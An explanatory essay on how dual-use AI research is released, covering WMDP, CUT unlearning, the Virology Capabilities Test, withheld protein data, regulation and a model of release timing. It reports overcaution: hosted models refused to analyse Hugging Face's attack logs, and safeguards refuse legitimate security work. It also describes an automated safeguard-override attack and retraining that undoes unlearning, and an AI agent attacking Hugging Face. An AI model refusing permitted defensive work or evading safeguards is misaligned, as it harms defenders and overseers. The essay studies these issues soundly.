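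The questions are a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Academics and consultants wrote them on specialised subjects close to weapons work, such as expert-level virology, and left out anything resembling instructions. They expected that a model without knowledge of these subjects would also lack the more dangerous knowledge. The set cost over $200,000 to develop, or about $48 a question.

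At least two experts from different organisations reviewed every question for quality. If an expert flagged a question as sensitive, the team dropped it at once. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped assess the set under US export rules.

The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and used them to test its assumption that the public questions could serve as a proxy for sensitive ones. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions. This was still true after the researchers removed much of the models' knowledge. The result supports the assumption, at least in biology, though two models are a small sample.

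When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 correctly answered 81.6% of the biology questions, 59.7% of the chemistry questions and 51.8% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less informative, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. It may also have memorised the answers, since the team drew many biology questions from open-access papers.

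Researchers now use a smaller version. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that it has about 1,270 biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions, nearly 500 fewer in total than in the original paper. Scores from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Making a model forget

Li and colleagues also wanted the benchmark to help researchers develop unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They published their own method, CUT.

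A neural network represents the text it is reading as lists of numbers in each layer. CUT compares these numbers when a prompt calls the model a novice in some subject with the numbers when the prompt calls it an expert. The difference, *h*, gives a direction from expert to novice. Training then moves the model's response to hazardous text in that direction, while holding its response to ordinary text in place. It does this by minimising

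‖*N*(*x*) − (*M*(*x*) + *ch*)‖² + *α*‖*N*(*y*) − *M*(*y*)‖²

- *M* and *N* are the internal numbers of the original model and the changed one.
- *x* is hazardous text and *y* is ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia.
- *c* sets how far to push the model towards the novice.
- *α* sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else.

The table gives accuracy before and after. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge, also with four choices per question.

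| Questions | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

Both models' scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell close to chance, but the models kept most of their general knowledge. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. Chemistry scores fell by only about four points. However, both models also lost ordinary knowledge of virology, which medical students and vaccine researchers need. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the changed model to the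 public and the original to approved users, a form of structured access.

The forgetting survived one kind of attack but not retraining. An automated search for character strings that override safeguards got the original Yi-34B to answer in under 50 steps, but the changed model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and seven hours of computing. The researchers tried this attack on only one question from each subject. When they trained a changed model on more cybersecurity text, its score recovered, so CUT does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

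Releasing these questions still looks like a good decision. Someone could use the answer key to train a model towards dangerous knowledge, but most of the material is available in published papers, and multiple-choice questions are a poor way to teach it. The release also gave people working on unlearning a common target, which was still in use two years later.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

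The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to laboratory practice. Its questions cover how to carry out an experiment and how to work out what has gone wrong in one, skills that scientists often learn from colleagues rather than from papers. The nonprofit SecureBio and its partners introduced the test in April 2025 with 322 questions written by virologists, many of them including images. To score a point, a person or model has to pick out every correct statement from a list.

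On SecureBio's virology test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of them. SecureBio published the method and results but kept the questions off the public internet, and it lets AI developers test their models by arrangement. Keeping the questions private prevents cheating, as it does for ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles, and keeps expert troubleshooting advice away from people who might misuse it.

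The test has since changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model released in November, says the full test has 279 questions. Since 172 of them require images, Beam answered only the other 107, on which experts score 21.1%. The report places Beam among the best models on these questions. It notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures practical knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through an attack from start to finish. The report also describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

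### Restricted access to protein-design data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and ten colleagues published a study in *Science* about how well this software handles AI-designed proteins. The findings could help companies improve their screening, but parts of the data could help someone evade it.

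The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the researchers had shown the paper to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, at a workshop in October 2023. McKelvey advised them not to distribute it. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the study, the team worked with four companies to test the screening software and develop fixes before the paper became public.

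Wittmann and colleagues published their findings but not the most sensitive data, including the AI-generated sequences. Researchers who want the withheld data must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes as a neutral third party. IBBIS decides whether to grant access based on who the applicants are and what they want the data for, so Wittmann and colleagues don't have to judge requests from their own critics and competitors.

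This was a good case for delay. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, it was more like a software flaw than like GPT-2, because a few known companies could install a fix without asking the public to change its habits.

| Work | What anyone can get | What the researchers held back | Who can see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions, answers and unlearning code | 122 sensitive biology questions | The benchmark's developers |
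| VCT | Method and results | The test questions | AI developers, by arrangement |
| Protein-design study | Findings | Sensitive data, including sequences | Researchers approved by IBBIS |

### What outsiders can no longer check

Outsiders can read WMDP's public questions, correct wrong answers and test any unlearning method on any open model. But they can't repeat the comparison with the 122 withheld questions, which is the main evidence that a low public score means a model also lacks more dangerous knowledge.

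Readers have to take more on trust with the VCT. Experts get nearly four-fifths of the questions wrong, either because the questions are very hard or because some of the official answers are disputable, and readers can't tell which without seeing the questions. The test's owners could reduce this doubt by letting independent virologists review a random sample and publish the error rate. The small number of questions adds uncertainty too, since a score of 50% on 107 questions could be about nine points too high or too low by chance alone.

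Critics of the protein study can at least apply for its data, but approval takes time, and checking credentials is likely to favor scientists at well-known universities over independent researchers. Other groups may also hesitate to build on data they cannot share with their own readers. In this case, these drawbacks seem smaller than the danger of posting the sequences, because the screening companies needed the sequences most and the researchers had worked with those companies from the start.

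### What conferences ask of authors

After the GPT-2 dispute, the Partnership on AI spent two years discussing publication with researchers, companies and civil society. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what their work adds, why they did it, its possible consequences and how much computing it took.
2. They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
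3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, when a team can still change its plans.
4. They should praise people who point out harms.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge whether authors have considered the consequences seriously.
6. They should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

The partnership separated the last two so that ordinary reviewers would not have to decide whether to suppress a paper. They would judge only the quality of the discussion, much as they judge whether authors have read earlier work.

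The partnership also wanted the amount of discussion to match the size of the advance, so a short statement and a citation would be enough for a small one. This is reasonable for face recognition, where the possible uses are fairly clear, but much less helpful for general techniques. The partnership itself notes that a new form of gradient descent has too many possible consequences to trace. Muon was such a method, and the transformer looked at first like progress in translation. The partnership also concedes that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point.

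Reporting a system's computing costs can help others estimate who could copy it, but it can also help attackers judge whether they could afford to. Leading companies have since stopped disclosing these costs for many models. The partnership lists a false sense of security among the risks of its own advice.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring a statement of broader impact in 2020. Of more than 9,000 papers submitted that year, the organisers sent 13 to ethics reviewers. They rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors addressed the reviewers' concerns.

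In 2021 NeurIPS moved these questions into a checklist, and the organisers now reject papers submitted without it. Authors must say whether they discuss harmful uses and, if they are releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, what safeguards are in place. An honest "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. Technical reviewers can refer a paper for ethics review, after which the programme chairs make the decision.

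There is little evidence that these rules change what authors release. The seven conditional acceptances show that reviewers can make some authors revise a paper, but not that anyone withheld code or data. Nobody has counted the papers that researchers redesigned or abandoned because they knew they would have to write a statement. The Partnership on AI found that some researchers thought that considering consequences was not their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Authors also often post a paper online before a conference has reviewed it.

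Public criticism has sometimes had a clearer effect. In 2020 MIT permanently withdrew an image dataset after people found that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. That June, a large group of researchers wrote to the publisher Springer to protest against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Springer replied that it had rejected the paper, which had been under consideration for a conference. Such protests depend on someone noticing a problem, and they usually come after the material is public.

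### Why full publication escapes US export controls

US export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to foreigners. The Export Administration Regulations cover products with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military ones. Both largely exempt information that is already public. The Export Administration Regulations also exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish without restrictions. Some items, including some encryption software, are not exempt.

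Because of the exemption, partial release can bring more legal work than full release, although it is usually safer. The civilian regulations generally stop applying to a method or a model's weights once researchers post them for everyone. Material shared only with selected people does not count as published, so giving it to a foreign colleague may require a licence, even within the same American laboratory, depending on the material and the colleague's country.

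In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open weights. The department announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

Direct controls on publication would face First Amendment challenges. American courts are especially reluctant to allow orders that block speech before it is published. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech, though the government can still regulate it for sufficiently strong reasons. It is less clear whether model weights are protected, because people can't read them as they can read code.

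The US government has occasionally tried to block publication. In 1979 it won a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. A court order is similarly unlikely to keep a training method secret when several laboratories are close to discovering it.

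### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act applies mainly to AI systems and models that companies put on the European market or into use. It excludes systems and models built solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Publishing a paper or a benchmark does not create duties under the Act.

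Open-source AI systems are also exempt unless they fall into categories such as prohibited or high-risk uses. Developers of open general-purpose models do not have to prepare the technical documentation that developers of closed models must provide to regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

These exemptions are narrower for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they release the weights. DeepSeek-R1's base model took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a similar model would fall below the threshold today.

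The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which would work for a hosted service but not for an open model that people have already downloaded.

### A proposed US ban on superintelligence

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stronger limits. On 23 September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that,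 companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

The wording had changed since the announcement. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

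The threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not cover most experiments on new techniques. Training Google's largest Hope model from scratch took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, some 13,000 times fewer. But the bill's second restriction has no such threshold. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Stan reports that the sponsors also list a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

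That language, read broadly, could cover models that keep learning after release. It would also greatly affect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one possesses it. Publishing a paper that describes a training method would seem to remain legal, since a paper is not a system, but building the system it describes might be illegal.

Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. A precursor trait is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the sponsors said in September that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, leading companies would already be breaking the law. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a researcher unsure whether an experiment counts might abandon it or keep the results quiet.

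Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but considers a permanent, unilateral ban excessive. The Act's sponsors partly address the concern about acting alone by making international agreements and export controls a goal of US policy. Until other countries agreed, though, researchers there could continue their work and publish it. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

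### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 goes further, because it would restrict research on techniques as well as large training runs. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

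MIRI would restrict research because a limit on computing power holds back AI performance only while methods stay about the same. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after two years what had previously taken 3.6 × 10²⁵. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the search for better methods.

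Large training runs need thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. Research on techniques is much harder to police, because one run of the NanoGPT speedrun costs about 50 cents and a useful idea can fit in an email. To enforce the ban, governments would have to rely on informants, interviews and surveillance of researchers. Officials would also have to decide which experiments were dangerous before anyone knew whether they worked. Conference reviewers already face this difficulty, but under the ban these decisions would carry criminal penalties.

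In the United States, a treaty cannot override the First Amendment, so a treaty that banned publishing would face the same constitutional challenge as a statute that did so. A ban on certain experiments would be easier to defend in court than a ban on describing them, but people could still share methods they had worked out on paper. MIRI acknowledges that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI methods could make its limits less effective.

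## A mathematical model of whom withholding delays

Embargoes, staged releases and research bans all aim to gain time, but they do not delay everyone equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the observation that withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A spy agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital has to wait. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding can put defenders further behind.

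Commey's calculation is about the weights of a finished dual-use model. It needs several changes before it applies to a technique such as Muon or Titans.

### Three groups and four policies

The calculation includes three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute for a withheld model. Opportunists would misuse the model only if it were easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who could use the model to protect their systems.

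The developer chooses among four policies:

1. **Controlled access:** people use the model through a hosted service or after approval.
2. **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and everyone can download it later.
3. **Safeguarded open weights:** everyone can download the model immediately, with refusals and other safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
4. **Minimally restricted open weights:** everyone can download it immediately, with few safeguards.

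### How much capability release adds

If the developer withholds the model, skilled adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. They may build one, steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access from a reseller or wait for a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group obtains one at a constant rate, *λ* per year, so its chance of success next week is the same whether it has been looking for a month or two years. The probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and its average wait is 1/*λ* years.

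Let *q* be the usefulness of the model to a group. If the developer releases it immediately, the group has *q* for certain. Otherwise it has *q* only if it has found a substitute, so its expected capability is *q*(1 − e^(−*λt*)). Release adds the difference:

*q* − *q*(1 − e^(−*λt*)) = *q*·e^(−*λt*)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The rate for opportunists is close to zero. The table shows what release adds if the model is equally useful to all three groups (*q* = 1).

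| Time since release | Skilled adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | About 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | About 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 1 |

Release adds less to skilled adversaries than to defenders because the adversaries were more likely to find a substitute anyway. This assumes the two groups find the model about equally useful. Commey's full baseline sets *q* at 1.10 for skilled adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more to adversaries for the first seven months, and after a year the difference is small (0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders).

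Release can also help skilled adversaries more than defenders. If skilled adversaries found substitutes at a rate of only 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would give the adversaries an extra 0.82 of a unit after a year and the defenders an extra 0.22.

### Why these figures do not settle the choice

A unit of capability can do more harm in some hands than it prevents in others. After one year, and before counting other benefits such as privacy and competition, release does more good than harm if

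0.50 × *D* > 0.39 × *S* + 1.00 × *O* + *I*

Here *D* is the harm that defenders prevent with one unit of capability, *S* and *O* are the harms that skilled adversaries and opportunists, respectively, cause with one unit, and *I* is any loss from being unable to recall the model.

If *D* and *S* are both 1 and *I* is zero, the left side exceeds the adversaries' term by 0.11, so release does net harm if opportunists cause more than about 11% as much harm per unit as skilled adversaries do. If defenders prevent twice as much harm per unit, that threshold rises to about 60%. The case for release therefore depends heavily on how many opportunists there are and what they would do, even when skilled adversaries are hard to delay.

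If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, the adversaries' term is zero for that state. Withholding then harms defenders without weakening the state, and only the terms for opportunists and permanent losses could justify it.

### When a head start for defenders works

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish putting protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year, skilled adversaries find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is

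*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey's baseline for *μ* is 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average. A six-month window succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year window 70%. Even an unlimited window succeeds only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute before the defenders finish. If defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (*λ* = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

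Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about such windows. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Giving both sides better models, from GPT-4o up to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made attacks more frequent and hardly helped the defender. Giving the defender the newer model early did help, and was the best policy in 80% to 95% of random draws, depending on the pair of models compared.

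The main reason for the disagreement is that the attacker in this game keeps the older model until the laboratory releases the new one. In Commey's formula, that means setting *λ* to zero, which raises the success rate of a one-year window to 92%. Landolt and colleagues also took their success rates from a panel of GPT-5.1 personas rather than from measurements. Their result is a good argument for giving defenders a lead where possible, but it does not show that a real laboratory could keep adversaries from catching up.

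Anthropic tried a defender-first window in April 2026, when it gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview, a closed model that is good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and the company found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

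By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of every severity, and maintainers had fixed 629, or 12%. At Commey's baseline rate, about three-quarters of defenders would finish within seven months. That rate looks too fast for volunteers, although the comparison is rough because many of the reports were recent. It may suit organisations with paid staff, such as Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model. Users also remain exposed until they install a published fix.

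Other people also seem to be finding the same flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of findings Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between early September and early November. Anthropic updates its records in irregular batches, so part of the increase may reflect the timing of those updates. Most of the people who found the same flaws may also have been defenders, since VulnCheck, a security company, knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it had traced to Anthropic. But if other defenders can find a flaw while its report waits in a queue, attackers can too.

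### Permanent losses and removable safeguards

Commey adds a one-time penalty to open release because nobody can recall the copies. It covers only losses that arise because release is permanent, and ordinary misuse is counted separately. In the baseline, the penalty is 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and zero for controlled access. Zero favors controlled access, because a provider can also suffer a break-in, a long outage or political capture, and Commey also tests higher values.

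Safeguards do nothing against skilled adversaries in this calculation, since those users remove them. They can still be worthwhile if they deter enough opportunists. At baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but reduce defenders' protection by 13%, for example by refusing legitimate security work. In a simplified version of the calculation, where a unit of protection prevents a unit of harm, safeguards prevent 0.38 units of misuse a year, while 0.20 units of protection and 0.06 units of other benefits are lost. Safeguards would no longer be worthwhile if defenders lost much more than 13% of their protection.

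A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how safeguards can obstruct defenders. Commey reports that the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the AI agent that had attacked it. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to arrange a fallback in advance.

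### Each policy can come out best

Commey combined all these effects and compared the policies at the baseline and in 2,048 other settings, varying thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Baseline score | Share of settings where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe misuse by opportunists, slow skilled adversaries | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Fairly high misuse, large benefits from eventual release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
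| Safeguarded open weights | Moderate misuse, many productive defenders | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Very little misuse | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the baseline and the ranges to illustrate the arguments, not from data, so the shares are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where its share is almost the same as that of safeguarded open weights. The best window at baseline, 1.72 years, is not a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit that Commey imposed.

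The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of settings when adversaries find substitutes slowly and 12.9% when they find them quickly. The share falls more, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the general benefits of release grow. So two people who agree about attackers could still disagree about release because they value privacy, competition and local control differently.

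### Do groups find substitutes at a constant rate?

A constant rate means that some adversaries find a substitute almost immediately and others take years. At a rate of 0.95 a year, 8% would have one after a month and 43% after seven months. A constant rate may be reasonable for theft, which could happen at any time, but it poorly describes waiting for a rival's release.

In cyber tests, open models have trailed closed ones by a fairly regular interval. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the recent gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a later model, GLM-5.3.

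Suppose an equivalent open model appeared after exactly seven months. Until then, releasing the first model would add almost a full unit to every group that had no other source. Afterwards it would add nothing, even to opportunists, whereas in the constant-rate version it still adds a full unit for them after a year. Withholding would then delay all of these groups by roughly the same seven months, and its value would depend on what defenders did in that time. This version is also too simple, because some people cannot run a large open model, and AISI warns that open developers may not match the unusually large advances of spring 2026 as quickly.

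A rival's release also breaks the assumption of independence, since it reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. The formula *q*·e^(−*λt*) still holds because it applies to one group at a time, but the chance that adversaries have a substitute while defenders have none depends on whether the groups' searches are independent. With independent searches at the baseline rates, that chance is 30% after a year. If rival releases account for 0.6 of each group's rate, it falls to 15%, although neither group's average wait has changed.

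Commey treats a large gap between attackers and defenders as disproportionately harmful. If both groups mostly depend on the same releases, withholding is less likely to leave defenders behind, which weakens one argument for openness. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes common shocks, such as releases that both groups use, and suggests giving theft, leaks, independent development and foreign releases separate rates.

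### What changes for a technique

A technique cannot be released with safeguards attached, so the group that invented it can only keep it private, share it first with selected people, or publish it. Sharing it early makes sense only if the recipients can use the time before others discover the same method to prepare something, such as tests for agents that learn after release.

People also need longer to use a technique, because somebody has to build it into a model. Commey's baseline leaves out such delays, but an extension includes them. If a group needs two years to use a publication, it gains nothing before then. At the baseline rates, publication adds only 0.15 of a unit for skilled adversaries and 0.25 for defenders after two years, because many of them would already have found an alternative. Opportunists gain nothing until someone releases a model that uses the technique.

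The delays differ between groups, and that difference can outweigh the difference in how fast they find substitutes. In Commey's test of unequal delays, immediate release beat the defender-first window only when defenders could use the model sooner than skilled adversaries. The organisations that can use a training method soonest are usually those with large computers, and they may be defenders or adversaries.

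The largest omission in Commey's calculation is the effect on the whole field. Commey treats capability as a fixed amount, *q*, that a group either has or lacks, but a better technique improves every later model trained with it, the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. If Muon's saving of about a third of the training data held for the largest models, it would equal about twelve weeks of progress at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The gain would last until others found something equivalent, and it would bring forward both useful and harmful abilities. By leaving this out, the calculation could make publishing a powerful technique look almost harmless.

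### What a release review could measure

Commey's substitution and deployment rates quantify two of the factors that Shevlane and Dafoe listed, but nobody has measured those rates for the relevant groups. Reviewers can measure some of the inputs, including how far open models trail in a particular ability, how long defenders take to install fixes, how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, and how much a substitute costs to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

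Commey proposes recording when each group could actually use a model, because the date its weights became available does not establish this. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Commey also proposes reopening a release decision if a new foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply or defenders fail to install the promised protections.

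It is much harder to measure how quickly a state could steal a model, or how many opportunists are waiting for one that is easy to get. A developer's estimates also need outside scrutiny, because the developer may earn more by restricting access or, if it wants its model to become a standard, by giving the model away.

For a technique, reviewers could test whether the savings grow or shrink with model size, and find the smallest computing budget at which it is useful. They could also give the draft paper to a trusted outside team and time how long the team takes to get the method working. This would estimate the delay between publication and use, though not how soon someone else would have the same idea.
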